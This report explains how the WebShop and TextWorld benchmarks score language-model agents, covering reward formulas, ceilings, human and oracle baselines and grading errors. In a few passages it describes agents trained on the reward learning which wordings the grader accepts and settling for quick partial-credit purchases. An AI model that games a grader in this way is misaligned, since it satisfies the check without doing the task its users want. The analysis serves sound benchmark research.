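# WebShop and TextWorld as Benchmarks for Language-Model Agents: What They Measure and How Near-Ceiling Scores Limit Comparisons

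## The two benchmarks and the terms needed to read their scores

WebShop and TextWorld are text-only environments for testing AI agents. WebShop simulates an online shop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. TextWorld generates text-adventure games of adjustable difficulty, in which a player reads a description of a room and types commands such as "open door". Researchers built both with other kinds of learning programs in mind, but now use them to compare agents that run on large language models, and methods meant to improve such agents. An agent of this kind is a language model run in a loop, reading text from an environment and responding with one action at a time. The environment is the program that shows the agent text, carries out its actions and assigns the reward.

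In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several agents through 200 tasks each from TextWorld and WebShop. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o won 99.5% of the TextWorld games, and the one built on the later GPT-5 won 100%. On WebShop, the same agents succeeded on 19% and 39% of the tasks, respectively.

We can conclude very little from the TextWorld scores. The gap is one game out of 200, and no agent could have beaten the GPT-4o agent by more than that. The WebShop gap is 40 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Even so, how good a score of 39% is depends on whether a perfect agent would score 100% or whether faulty tasks or a poor search engine would keep it well below that.

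### Where the benchmarks come from

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earlier of the two benchmarks, a sandbox for training and testing reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The team built it because adventure games written for people, such as *Zork* (1980), were too hard for the learning algorithms of the day. These games also pose most of their problems at once, so it is hard to tell why an agent fails. The player has to guess which commands the game will understand, remember what is in rooms now out of sight, and carry out long chains of actions before receiving any reward.

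A researcher could use TextWorld to study these difficulties one at a time. The simplest game might have one room and two objects, with the goal of eating the edible one. If the agent succeeded, the researcher could add rooms, locked doors and longer quests. TextWorld could also generate any number of similar games with different contents, so an agent could train on some and be tested on others.

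Geoff Gordon, a research manager at the Montreal lab that released the software, explained its appeal in Microsoft Research's *TextWorld* announcement. Reinforcement learning had famously succeeded in games like Go and Ms. Pac-Man, where observations and actions are fairly simple, but a TextWorld agent has to read and produce language. A large language model can do both before it has played a single game, which probably explains a good part of why recent agents win so easily.

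Four years later, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) at Princeton University introduced *WebShop*. They wanted a task that used the messy language of the real web and could be scored automatically. Earlier web tasks tended to involve a single decision or a few pages, or needed people to give feedback. The team filled a mock shop with more than a million products copied from amazon.com and paid crowd workers to write shopping requests. They also wrote a program that computes a reward by comparing the purchased product with the request, so an agent can practise or be tested thousands of times. They hoped that skills learned in the mock shop would carry over to real ones, and tried their agents on Amazon and eBay.

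Those first WebShop agents used small language models, which the team trained on records of people shopping and, in some cases, trained further by reinforcement learning. The present style of agent arrived later the same year with *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author. *ReAct* gave Google's large model PaLM a worked example of a shopping trip in the prompt, with no further training for WebShop.

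Both benchmarks are still used. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes results on WebShop. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which is about a way to make language models explore more, uses TextWorld's cooking games, in which the agent finds and prepares the ingredients of a recipe. Huang and colleagues study world models, which are language models trained to predict how an environment will respond so that they can be used in its place. The scores quoted above are their agents' scores in the real environments, which served as the point of reference.

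### One episode of each

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to success, failure or a cut-off. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each benchmark.

In the WebShop episode, the request is for men's sleepwear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, for daily wear, in a colour labelled "multi 7", size x-large, for under 80 dollars. The agent can only search on the opening page, so it types in keywords from the request. The shop returns the first page of 50 results, with a code, title and price for each product. The agent opens the first one, a long-sleeved pyjama set at $43.59, and gets a product page with buttons for size and colour. It clicks x-large, then "multi 7", and three steps later clicks "buy now", its seventh action, which ends the episode. The environment checks the purchase against the request and records a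 success.

The TextWorld episode begins in a bedroom with an antique trunk, a chest of drawers, a bed and a closed wooden door. The agent opens the trunk, finds an old key and takes it. It examines the door (which achieves nothing), unlocks it with the key, opens it and walks east into a kitchen with a stove. The rest of the quest is to go south to the living room, take some milk from the couch, return north to the kitchen and put the milk on the stove, which wins the game.

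The two episodes require rather different things of the agent. The TextWorld agent starts with instructions that give the whole quest in order, from the trunk to the stove. It also sees a list of admissible commands, which are those the game will accept in its current state. Côté and colleagues treat using that list as playing a different type of game, in which the player picks from a menu instead of composing commands. Following the instructions exactly takes nine commands. The agent used at least ten, and it could have used dozens more and still won. The WebShop agent also gets a list of the buttons it may click, but it has to decide for itself which words to search for and which of the 50 products to open.

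Not every TextWorld game gives this much help, so the phrase "a TextWorld score" can mislead. Each score is for a particular set of games with a particular amount of help.

### How a language model plays

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, researchers write a small program that passes text between the model and the environment.

The program starts the environment and collects the first observation, which is the text the environment shows: the request and the search page in WebShop, or the quest and the bedroom in TextWorld. It puts this after a standing prompt that explains the rules. In the WebShop prompt that Li and colleagues use, for example, the model may search with any words but may click only on items in the current list, and an invalid action has no effect. The model then writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, followed by one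 action. The program extracts the action and passes it to the environment, which returns the next observation. The program adds that observation to the running record, which the model reads before writing its next thought and action.

In ReAct, a thought only changes the text that the model reads before its next action. It never reaches the environment, so it cannot open a door or select a size. Yao and colleagues also ran the same model without thoughts and reported that version as a separate method with its own score.

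So a score measures the model, prompt and loop together. "GPT-5 scores 39% on WebShop" means that GPT-5 scored 39% with a particular prompt, amount of help and limit on actions. Two teams can test the same model correctly and publish different scores because their setups differ.

### From episodes to scores

The step limit is the maximum number of actions an agent may take in an episode. When the agent reaches it, the researcher's program stops the episode, even if the task is unfinished. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 50 on both benchmarks. An episode can also fail much sooner. A WebShop agent cannot correct a wrong purchase, and in TextWorld's treasure-hunt games, picking up the wrong object ends the game.

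The reward is the environment's numerical grade for what the agent did. TextWorld's generated games usually give a positive reward only for winning. WebShop gives a reward from 0 to 1 at purchase, depending on how much of the request the product meets. For example, an agent that buys the right pyjamas in the wrong size gets part of the reward.

WebShop therefore has two main measures, both defined in the original paper by Yao and colleagues. The task score is the average reward over all episodes, times 100, so it gives partial credit. The success rate is the share of episodes that earn the full reward, which *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* defines as a final reward of exactly 1.0. The wrong-size pyjamas raise the task score but not the success rate.

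A run's task score is never lower than its success rate, because a full success counts fully toward both and a near miss counts only toward the task score. Both measures range from 0 to 100, and papers often print them in adjacent columns. A reader who compares one agent's task score with another's success rate will overrate the first agent, sometimes by a lot. The 19% and 39% above are success rates.

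TextWorld scores can be confused in the same way, though the difference is easier to miss. The 99.5% and 100% are also success rates, meaning the percentage of games won outright. But some text games award points along the way, and *DORA Explorer* reports the average percentage of available points earned. Because that measure gives partial credit, it should not be compared directly with a success rate.

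### Ceiling, reachable maximum and headroom

Suppose 20 of the 30 pupils in a class get full marks on an exam. The teacher can tell that those 20 have learned the material, but she can't rank them because the exam had no question that only the strongest could answer. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. The exam still works as a pass-or-fail test.

Suppose one exam question, worth five marks out of 100, has a misprint that makes it impossible to answer. The highest possible mark is then 95, so a pupil who scores 93 is two marks below the maximum rather than seven.

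A benchmark's reachable maximum is the success rate a perfect agent would get, given the scoring rule, any faulty tasks and, for WebShop, the shop's search engine. Headroom is the difference between a score and that maximum. A score is near the ceiling when the headroom is too small for better agents to score much higher.

TextWorld's generator guarantees that every game has a winning sequence of commands, so the maximum achievable score is 100% if the step limit is long enough. The GPT-4o agent scored half a percentage point below that. For WebShop, the scale alone doesn't show what maximum is achievable. If it is well below 100%, the 39% score is closer to the maximum than it appears.

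Small headroom matters most when someone wants to know whether a new method works. If a training method made the GPT-4o agent much better at text adventures in general, it could still show a gain of at most one game on these 200, and a careless reader would dismiss it. *SimGuide* (2026), which studies agents that plan around a user's preferences, reports a similar problem on another benchmark. With the strongest model tested, two comparisons did not reach statistical significance, and both sides of each comparison were already near the ceiling. *SimGuide* attributes this to the measuring instrument and does not count it as evidence against the methods. That seems right, although the scores would also be close if the methods did not differ.

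Averaging the two benchmark scores does not help either. The GPT-4o agent would average 59.25% and the GPT-5 agent 69.5%. TextWorld contributes only 0.25 points of that 10.25-point lead, so the lead is simply about half the WebShop gap.

Researchers also describe some benchmarks as saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses the word only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's estimated ceiling. If the top scores are alike but the ceiling is still some way off, the paper calls the benchmark "stagnated". Because the definition depends on the best current models, a set of games that those models all win may still separate weaker ones. The definition also makes it important to know the highest reachable score. If several strong agents all scored about 60% on WebShop, they might share a weakness that better agents will overcome,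 or they might have run out of tasks that anyone can solve, and the scores alone would look the same in either case.

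## How a WebShop task is built and scored

How close a WebShop score comes to the reachable maximum depends on what the shop stocks, how people wrote the requests and how the program grades a purchase. Yao and colleagues describe all three in enough detail for a reader to work out most rewards by hand, but they printed one condition in the grading rule the wrong way round.

### The shop

The shop holds 1,181,436 products copied from amazon.com, in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Each product has a title, a price and descriptive text. Many also have options, which are buttons for things like size, colour, flavour or pack size.

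An agent moves between four types of page. The search page has a search box. The results page lists ten products at a time. The item page shows one product with its price, its options and the "buy now" button, and the item-detail page shows a longer description of that product. The agent can search or click, but never has both actions available on the same page, so it has to click "back to search" before it can try another search. Clicking an option selects it and leaves the agent on the item page.

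The environment can show these pages as ordinary web pages or as stripped-down text. The paper's human participants used the web pages, and the models used the text. A text-only agent loses little, because the requests and the grading rely only on text. When the team stopped giving product images to one of its models, the task score fell only from 60.6 to 60.3.

The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. It does not account for meaning, so a search for "couch" does not favour a listing that only says "sofa". Each search returns the 50 top-ranked products across five results pages. To see lower-ranked products, the agent has to search again with different words.

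When Yao and colleagues pasted each whole request into the search box, the product it described appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it was not among the 50 results. An agent that never rewrites its search therefore often has to choose from results that don't include the right product.

The search engine is also fixed, so the same search always returns the same 50 products to every agent, which is not true of the real Amazon. If an agent gets different outcomes on two attempts at the same task, the difference comes from the agent, which can vary because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

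WebShop loads only 1,000 products by default so that it starts faster, according to the installation notes from Yao and colleagues. Users have to edit a settings file to load the full shop. With 1,000 products, far fewer similar items can fill the 50 places in the search results, so finding a suitable one should be much easier. Scores from the small shop are therefore not comparable with scores from the full shop.

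### From a product to a request

Every request began with a real product in the shop, called the target. A crowd worker looked at the target's page and wrote a request that would lead a shopping assistant to it.

A WebShop request can mention two kinds of product properties, options and attributes. Options are already listed on the product page. Attributes are short phrases, such as "dry skin" or "long lasting", that describe a product in general. To find them, a program scored every two-word phrase in each category's product titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, a measure that is high for phrases common in one text but rare in the rest. The researchers then reviewed the top 200 phrases for each category and removed the bad ones, including "oz ml", which is meaningless, and "hair color", which is too vague to describe a product. This left 670 attributes, and the average product has about three.

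The agent can see the title and description from which the program took the attributes, but not the list of attributes.

The workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw the target product's title, category, attributes and options. Each request had to mention at least one attribute and, if the product had options, at least one option, and workers ticked a box for each one they used. They could paraphrase but could not copy the title. They earned 15 cents per request and wrote 12,087 requests, averaging about 16 words each.

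WebShop grades a purchase by checking it against the ticked attributes and options and a price limit, without interpreting the worker's sentence. The team set the price limit above the target's own price. In the released data, the limit usually appears as a stock phrase at the end of the request, such as "and price lower than 50.00 dollars".

In one of the paper's examples, the agent must find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, have puffy soles, and are priced under 90 dollars. The answer key contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour "black and blue"), and the price limit. Neither attribute is given to the agent in those words, so it has to infer that shoes for rainy weather are probably waterproof, and then find a listing that describes them that way.

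Yao and colleagues divided the 12,087 requests at random into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 500 for testing. Because the split is random, an agent trained on WebShop is tested on new requests for familiar kinds of product. They suggest that later work could make the test harder, for example by keeping whole product categories out of training. A language model that works only from a prompt doesn't need the training set, but it is still scored on the same kind of requests.

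### The reward for a purchase

When the agent clicks "buy now", the environment calculates the reward:

r = t × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

Here A is the number of attributes in the answer key, and a is how many of them the purchased product has. O is the number of options in the key, and o is how many of them the agent selected. The price term p is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the denominator is for the price requirement, so the fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets. The multiplier t reduces the reward if the agent bought the wrong type of product and is 1 otherwise.

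For the sneakers, A is 2 and O is 1, which makes four requirements with the price. Suppose the agent finds waterproof sneakers with soft soles for 80 dollars but buys them in white. The purchase meets the attribute and price requirements but not the option, so the reward is (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The episode adds 0.75 to the total used to compute the task score but doesn't count as a success. Other purchases would score as follows.

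| Purchase | Attributes met | Option met | Price met | t | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue, $80 | 2 of 2 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The same sneakers in white, $80 | 2 of 2 | no | yes | 1 | 0.75 | no |
| The same sneakers in black and blue, $95 | 2 of 2 | yes | no | 1 | 0.75 | no |
| Soft-soled canvas sneakers in white, $40 | 1 of 2 | no | yes | 1 | 0.5 | no |
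| A waterproof phone case in black and blue, $15 | 1 of 2 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | no |

All requirements count equally, even if a shopper would care more about some than others, so a single mistake lowers the reward less when the request has more requirements. A wrong colour takes away a third of the full reward if the key has one attribute and one option, but only a sixth if it has three attributes and two options. The price requirement is usually easy to meet, since any cheap product satisfies it.

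### The product-type multiplier

Without t, an agent could earn substantial reward for buying the wrong kind of product. In an example from Yao and colleagues, butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and both come in packs of two.

The multiplier t depends mostly on the titles of the target and the purchased product. A language-processing program picks out the nouns in both titles, and the environment calculates the share of the target's nouns that also appear in the purchased product's title. If the share is zero, t is 0, and if it is above zero but below 0.1, t is 0.1. The paper and the code agree up to this point.

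They disagree about when t should be 0.5. The paper sets it to 0.5 when the title overlap is above 0.2 and both the broad and detailed categories match. But those are signs that the agent has bought the right type of product. An agent that bought the target itself would meet all three conditions, so it would lose half its reward and could never succeed.

The paper's own results rule this out. In a sample of 100 purchases by its most skilled human shoppers, the average type score was 100%, which could hardly happen if good matches scored 0.5. The same mistaken conditions appear in *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors.

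The released code has the sensible version, and it is the one that runs when somebody uses WebShop.

| t | Condition as printed | Condition in the released code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No title nouns in common | The same |
| 0.1 | Title overlap below 0.1 | The same |
| 0.5 | Title overlap above 0.2, and both category checks match | Title overlap from 0.1 to 0.2, and neither category check matches |
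| 1 | Everything else | Everything else |

The code's two category checks also differ slightly from the paper's description. The first tests whether the same search term found the purchased and target products when they were copied from Amazon. The second tests whether their Amazon category paths, such as "Beauty & Personal Care > Skin Care > Eyes", share at least two names. Passing either check avoids the 0.5 penalty. A researcher who rewrites the reward from the paper alone will penalise the best purchases.

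Even the correct version can score a purchase too low, because a very low title overlap overrides a category match. In one recorded purchase, the buyer responded to a request for fluoride-free toothpaste under $40 by choosing a fluoride-free toothpaste for $9.22. The category matched, but the product's title contained only about 6% of the nouns in the target's title, so t was 0.1 and the reward fell from 0.67 to 0.07.

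### How the code matches attributes and options

The formula counts matches, so the score also depends on what the program accepts as a match. Yang describes the original method as exact matching. If the key lists "lightweight", a product described as "easy to carry" or "light weight", with a space, gets no credit.

The code in the public repository matches more loosely than this. It compares each attribute in the key with each attribute of the purchased product and accepts a match if their fuzzy text similarity is above 85 out of 100. If no attribute matches, it looks for the exact phrase in the product's title, feature list and description. It compares options in the same fuzzy way, but only with those the agent selected. In one recorded purchase, a buyer who was asked for brown oxford shoes in size "11 x-wide" chose "11 xx-wide" and got full credit for the options.

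The code still doesn't recognize synonyms, so "easy to carry" fails as before. Yang and a related paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, propose a second version of the reward that accepts them. That version would tend to give higher scores for the same purchases, so researchers who use it should report that they did.

An agent can lose reward by not clicking an option that the product's title already specifies. Another recorded request was for a black digital alarm clock with Bluetooth. The buyer found one with "Color : Black" in its title and bought it without clicking the "black" button. Because no colour option had been selected, the reward was 0.67. Yao and colleagues told their human shoppers to select the matching options even when the title already gave the information. A language model whose prompt leaves out that advice may fail tasks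 that it has understood.

### Why a different product can earn the full reward

The formula scores a purchase on whether it has the right properties, falls within the price limit and is the right type of product. The agent doesn't have to buy the target itself. The shop has more than a million products, so several will often qualify. Yao and colleagues give the example of a request for a red shirt, which any red shirt would satisfy even though the worker had a particular one in mind.

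A product other than the target can earn the full reward, since the type multiplier t can be 1 even when the two titles have little in common. One recorded request was for a soft, long-handled shower brush under $30. The buyer chose an $8.70 brush whose title contained about 27% of the nouns in the target's title, and earned a reward of 1.

This seems the right way to grade shopping, because the person asking would presumably be happy with either brush, and an agent could not be expected to guess which one the worker was looking at. It also means that an agent can succeed even if the target never appears in its search results.

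The drawback is that the program accepts some bad purchases. For example, in one recorded task the request was for a medium T-shirt with long sleeves, but the agent bought a shirt with "Short Sleeve" in its title. The reward was 1, presumably because the words "long sleeve" appeared elsewhere in the listing. So a reward of 1 means that the purchase passed the program's checks, and such a purchase usually but not always meets the request.

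### When the two measures rank agents differently

The task score and the success rate come from the same rewards, but they can put two agents in opposite orders.

Task score and success rate can rank two agents in opposite orders. For example, two agents might each attempt the same 100 requests. The first buys exactly the right product 40 times and earns nothing the other 60 times because it reaches the step limit while still searching. Its task score is 40 and its success rate is 40%. The second agent buys exactly the right product only 20 times, but in the other 80 episodes it buys something that meets three of the four requirements, which earns a reward of 0.75. Its success rate is 20%, but its task score is (20 × 1 + 80 × 0.75) / 100 × 100 = 80.

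Which agent is better depends on what the comparison is for. A shopper who would have to return shoes in the wrong size should prefer the careful agent. A researcher who wants to see whether a weak agent is improving may learn more from the task score, because the success rate counts only perfect purchases and can stay near zero while the agent gets better.

The first WebShop agents show a milder version of the same effect. Yao and colleagues started with a simple rule that needs no learning. It pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. This rule scored 45.6 out of 100 but succeeded on only 9.6% of the test requests. A task score of 50 is therefore only 4.4 points higher than the score of an agent that reads nothing after the search.

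The team trained the next agent to imitate human shoppers, using 1,012 recorded shopping trips. The agent used two small language models of the time, BART to turn a request into a search and BERT to choose which button to click. It scored 59.9 and succeeded 29.1% of the time. Much of that performance came from BERT's earlier training on general text. When the team started the clicking model from random values instead, the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

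The team then trained the clicking model further in the shop, using reinforcement learning to adjust its choices towards higher reward. BART was left unchanged and supplied ten possible searches. The task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The paper treats a different agent as the best in two places, and each choice is reasonable. The introduction picks the second agent for its score, while a later comparison with human shoppers uses the first agent's 29.1% as the best model's success rate.

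Reinforcement learning taught the agent to find a roughly suitable product and buy it quickly. Its average episode shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and it looked at fewer products and tried fewer searches. Its scores for attributes, price and product type rose, but its score for options, the share of requested options that it selected, fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

The training method probably encouraged this. It trained the agent to maximise average reward, which is what the task score measures. A purchase worth 0.75 scores well by that standard, and a complete success would have earned only 0.25 more. The method can also count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which would further favour finishing quickly.

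The 0.4-point drop in success rate amounts to two of the 500 test requests. Across three training runs of the imitation agent from different random starting points, the success rate varied by about 2.4 points and the task score by about 1.9. So we cannot say that reinforcement learning made the agent succeed less often, and the 2.5-point rise in task score is not far outside the normal variation.

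The fall in the option score is more convincing, because it also happened on Amazon and eBay. Yao and colleagues tested both agents on 100 requests at each of the real sites and graded the purchases by hand with the same formula. On Amazon, reinforcement learning raised the task score from 61.5 to 65.9, while success went from 27% to 25% and the option score fell from 53.7 to 47.0. On eBay, the task score rose from 58.2 to 62.3, success stayed at 21%, and the option score fell from 52.3 to 39.5. In all three shops, the task score rose while the agent became worse at picking the right size or colour, so a reader who saw only the task score would miss the decline.

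## What a WebShop score measures and how high it can go

The GPT-5 agent's success rate on WebShop is 39%, but 100% may be impossible for any agent. The best evidence on the highest achievable rate comes from the original paper, which reports results for trained people and for a program that could see the answer key.

### How well people do

Yao and colleagues recruited their human shoppers through Mechanical Turk and gave each candidate five trial tasks. The 13 who averaged a reward above 0.75 qualified, and the team called the top seven "experts". Eight of the 13, including five experts, took part in the evaluation on the 500 test requests, earning 70 cents per completed episode.

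| Shoppers | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| All eight participants | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Best worker | 87.4 | 69.5% |
| Weakest worker | 45.8 | 10% |

These people had more help than an ordinary shopper. They had written instructions to try several searches, check every requirement against the listing's text, and look for options that matched the request almost word for word. They also saw their score after each purchase, so they could learn what raised it. Even so, some failed through impatience, running one search and buying the first product they opened although it lacked the requested option. The best worker's success rate was about ten percentage points higher than the experts' average, so people can do better than that average.

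The experts' figure of 82.1 is a task score, but it is easy to mistake for a success rate. Steel.dev, a company that publishes benchmark leaderboards, lists it as "Human score 82.1%". A reader who compared that with an agent's 50% success rate would think the agent was 32 points behind the experts, when the gap in success rate is less than ten points.

### What a shopper with the answer key could buy

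To find out how much of the difficulty lies in searching and how much in choosing, Yao and colleagues built a "choice oracle", a program that takes a search query, tries every combination of options on each of the 50 results and buys whatever earns the highest reward. It can do this because it sees the attributes and options in the answer key. One episode takes it hundreds or thousands of steps, while the experts averaged about 11.

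The team ran the oracle on the 500 test requests with queries from four sources.

| Query given to the oracle | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of the request | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| The query written by the BART model | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| The experts' first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| The experts' last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

For 439 of the 500 requests (87.8%), the results of the experts' last query included at least one purchase that would earn the full reward. The experts succeeded on 59.6%, so they lost about 28 percentage points after the search, when they had to pick a product and its options.

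*ChatShop* (Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra, 2024) reports a similar figure. Searching with the text of each request returned a product worth the full reward among the 50 results 86.8% of the time. The share is high even though the target itself is usually missing from the results, because other products can also earn the full reward.

The 87.8% figure is only a guide to the maximum reachable score, because the oracle gets one query per request and a better query could return the target. Yao and colleagues note that searching for the target's name almost always puts it first in the results, and the target should meet every requirement in its answer key. An agent doesn't know that name, but it can search several times with different words and choose from everything it finds.

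The oracle also has advantages that no real agent has. If two listings seem to fit the request but only one has the attribute that the worker ticked, the oracle buys the right one, while an agent has to guess. An agent with a 50-step limit can open only about two dozen products, since each one takes a click to open and another to go back.

These errors have opposite effects, so a reasonable estimate of the maximum score is somewhere in the high eighties. That would put the GPT-5 agent nearly 50 points below the maximum. The estimate applies only roughly to that agent, because Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 tasks rather than these 500 requests, but its score is clearly not near WebShop's ceiling.

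The maximum score also depends on how a team sets up the shop. The oracle's results don't apply to the 1,000-product version. The original code also draws prices and price limits at random each time it starts, according to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to repair failed agent runs. A product just under the limit in one run may be over it in the next unless the researcher fixes the random seed, the number that determines those draws.

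The step limit can be just as important. In an early trial for the same study, an agent built on a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of episodes when the limit was 15, so the team raised it to 25. To find the maximum for a particular setup, a researcher can run the oracle's procedure on it by searching with each request, scoring every result with every combination of options, and counting how many requests have a purchase that scores 1.

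### Purchases that the program scores wrongly

The grading program checks for particular words, so it can mark down a purchase that a person would accept. To measure how often this happens, Yao and colleagues randomly sampled 100 episodes from the expert workers and 100 from the average workers, then rescored the purchases by hand. They used the same reward formula but gave credit for synonyms. To avoid bias, they did not look at the automatic scores until they finished.

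| Workers | Automatic task score | Score by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Expert | 81.5 | 89.9 |

No purchase scored lower by hand than it did automatically. Hand scoring raised the experts' score by 8.4 points but the average workers' by only 1.4, probably because careless shoppers mostly make real mistakes, which lose credit under either method, while careful shoppers more often find a suitable product whose listing is worded differently from the request. The experts' attribute score, the share of requested attributes that the purchase had, rose from 78.1 to 88.2.

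The automatic score underrates good shoppers the most. In hand scoring, the experts led the average workers by 13.6 points, but in automatic scoring they led by only 6.6. The automatic score could also understate the gap between two agents when one is much better at understanding what a listing means.

Synonyms seem to explain most of the shortfall. The second version of the reward in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* accepts synonyms, and it raised the automatic score from 81.5 to 87.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the hand score. The gap may also be somewhat smaller with the public code, which matches more loosely.

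Language-model agents lose credit in the same way. In *LASER*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 WebShop agent that succeeded on 50.0% of the test requests. They then examined 30 of its failures on the development requests by hand.

- In 12 cases the agent had used a suitable query, but none of the products that came back met the request.
- In 9 cases the agent had missed a detail. For example, it bought women's shoes in the right colour and size that did not have high heels, and earned 0.8.
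- In the other 9 cases the team thought the purchase was good enough. One request was for a green table lamp for a living room, and the agent bought one within the budget but earned only 0.666.

If 30% of the agent's failures on the test requests were also acceptable purchases, its true success rate would be about 65%. This estimate is loose because, with only 30 cases, the real share could easily be 15% or 50%, and because the team was judging its own agent's purchases.

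The program also gives too much credit at times, as with the short-sleeved shirt that earned full reward for a long-sleeved request. The hand check was poorly suited to finding these errors because its change to the scoring rule could only add credit. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an episode in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for buying a makeup palette, although the agent wrote in its reasoning that the product did not match the request. That reasoning may have been wrong. In another episode, an agent earned 0.727 for a man's shirt that the seller did not offer in the requested colour or size.

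### When an agent beats the human experts

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to rank the 50 search results for each request, using the request and each product's text as input and the rewards to teach it to put high-reward products first. A script can open every product and record its text, so their system needed no agent to navigate the shop. On the development requests, the model's top choices had a success rate of 78.3% and an average reward of 87.2 out of 100, compared with 59.6% and 82.1 for the human experts on the test requests.

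This was an easier test than the one the experts took, because Chen and colleagues left out the selection of options. They argue that this step only requires exact string matching. But experts who had instructions to select every matching option still averaged only 73.9 out of 100 for options on WebShop, so leaving them out probably removed a good part of the difficulty. (Some of that loss comes from choosing a product that doesn't offer the right option in the first place.)

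A more general problem with comparing a trained agent to the experts is that an agent trained on WebShop's reward can learn which wordings the program accepts. If the program gives credit for "long lasting" but not for "durable", training will push the agent towards listings that contain the accepted phrase. The experts had a guide and saw their scores, but they didn't have thousands of graded examples to learn from.

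An agent that beats 59.6% therefore meets the program's criteria more often than the experts did, but it may or may not be the better shopper. Suppose a trained agent has a task score of 85, above the experts' 82.1. If it had already learned the accepted wordings, a hand check might raise its score very little, leaving it below the experts' 89.9. Someone would have to score a sample of both sets of purchases by hand to find out which shopper is better.

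Chen and colleagues conclude that WebShop mainly tests whether an agent can match a request to a product description, and that it requires little planning or exploration. That seems mostly right for a system that can read all 50 listings. But an agent with a tight step limit still has to decide which products to open and when to search again.

### Which skills raise the score

Careful shoppers lose almost no points on two of the reward's four parts, price and product type. The experts in the hand-checked sample got full marks for both, so almost all the points they lost were for attributes and options. The gap between the experts and the first trained agents was largest for options, where the experts averaged 73.9 and the imitation agent averaged 45.2.

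One request in the original paper, for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, shows why options are hard to match. Listings tend to abbreviate such sizes, so a search that includes "inches", "width" and "height" works badly. The human shopper noticed this, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", found a product with the option "66"w x 66"h" and earned the full reward in eight actions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning ran one search with the wrong width, bought a product without selecting any option and earned 0.2.

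Language-model agents also fail by not buying anything. Huang and colleagues examined the WebShop failures of four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The model with 0.6 billion parameters bought the wrong item in 72.2% of its failures, and the one with 1.7 billion did so in 38.9%. The models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters stopped before buying anything in 74.3% and 74.6% of their failures, respectively.

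None of these episodes reached the 50-step limit. The smallest model averaged 8.5 steps and the 14-billion-parameter model 17.3. The larger models took more steps on each request and then often stopped without buying anything. An episode without a purchase scores zero, even if the agent has just viewed a product that would have scored 0.75.

The LASER agent remembers the products it has looked at and rejected, and if it is about to run out of steps, the program makes it buy one of them. This raised its task score from 71.2 to 75.6 but its success rate only from 48.4% to 50.0%, as one would expect if most of the forced purchases met most but not all of the requirements. A WebShop score therefore depends partly on whether the agent, or the program around it, is set up to buy something when nothing looks perfect. Two agents that understand products equally well could differ by several points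 of task score for this reason alone.

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises the prompts, tools and settings around a language model. In its WebShop run, many of the early failures were loops in which the agent kept searching or turning pages. As the revisions reduced these, most of the remaining failures were misjudgements about products, such as buying the wrong item or colour. In 17% of the failures, the product was close but the agent had not verified a detail such as sleeve length. So a gain on WebShop can come from better navigation or better reading, depending on where the agent started. It helps if a paper reports the types of failure as well as the score.

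### The same agents on Amazon and eBay

A good WebShop score would mean little if it depended on quirks of the mock shop. To check this, Yao and colleagues tested their agents on Amazon and eBay without training them further. A script converted each real page into WebShop's text format and translated the agent's choices back into web addresses. Clicking "buy now" ended the episode without placing an order. Ma and colleagues later repeated the Amazon test with LASER.

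Each cell gives the task score followed by the success rate.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first search result | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation agent | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| LASER | 75.6 / 50.0% | 85.4 / 62.0% | not tested |
| People (experts on WebShop) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

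The shoppers rank in the same order by task score on all three sites, which suggests that a large lead on WebShop reflects something that also helps in a real shop. Smaller leads are less certain, because one request in 100 changes the success rate by a full percentage point. LASER's success rate on Amazon is three points below people's, a difference of only three requests.

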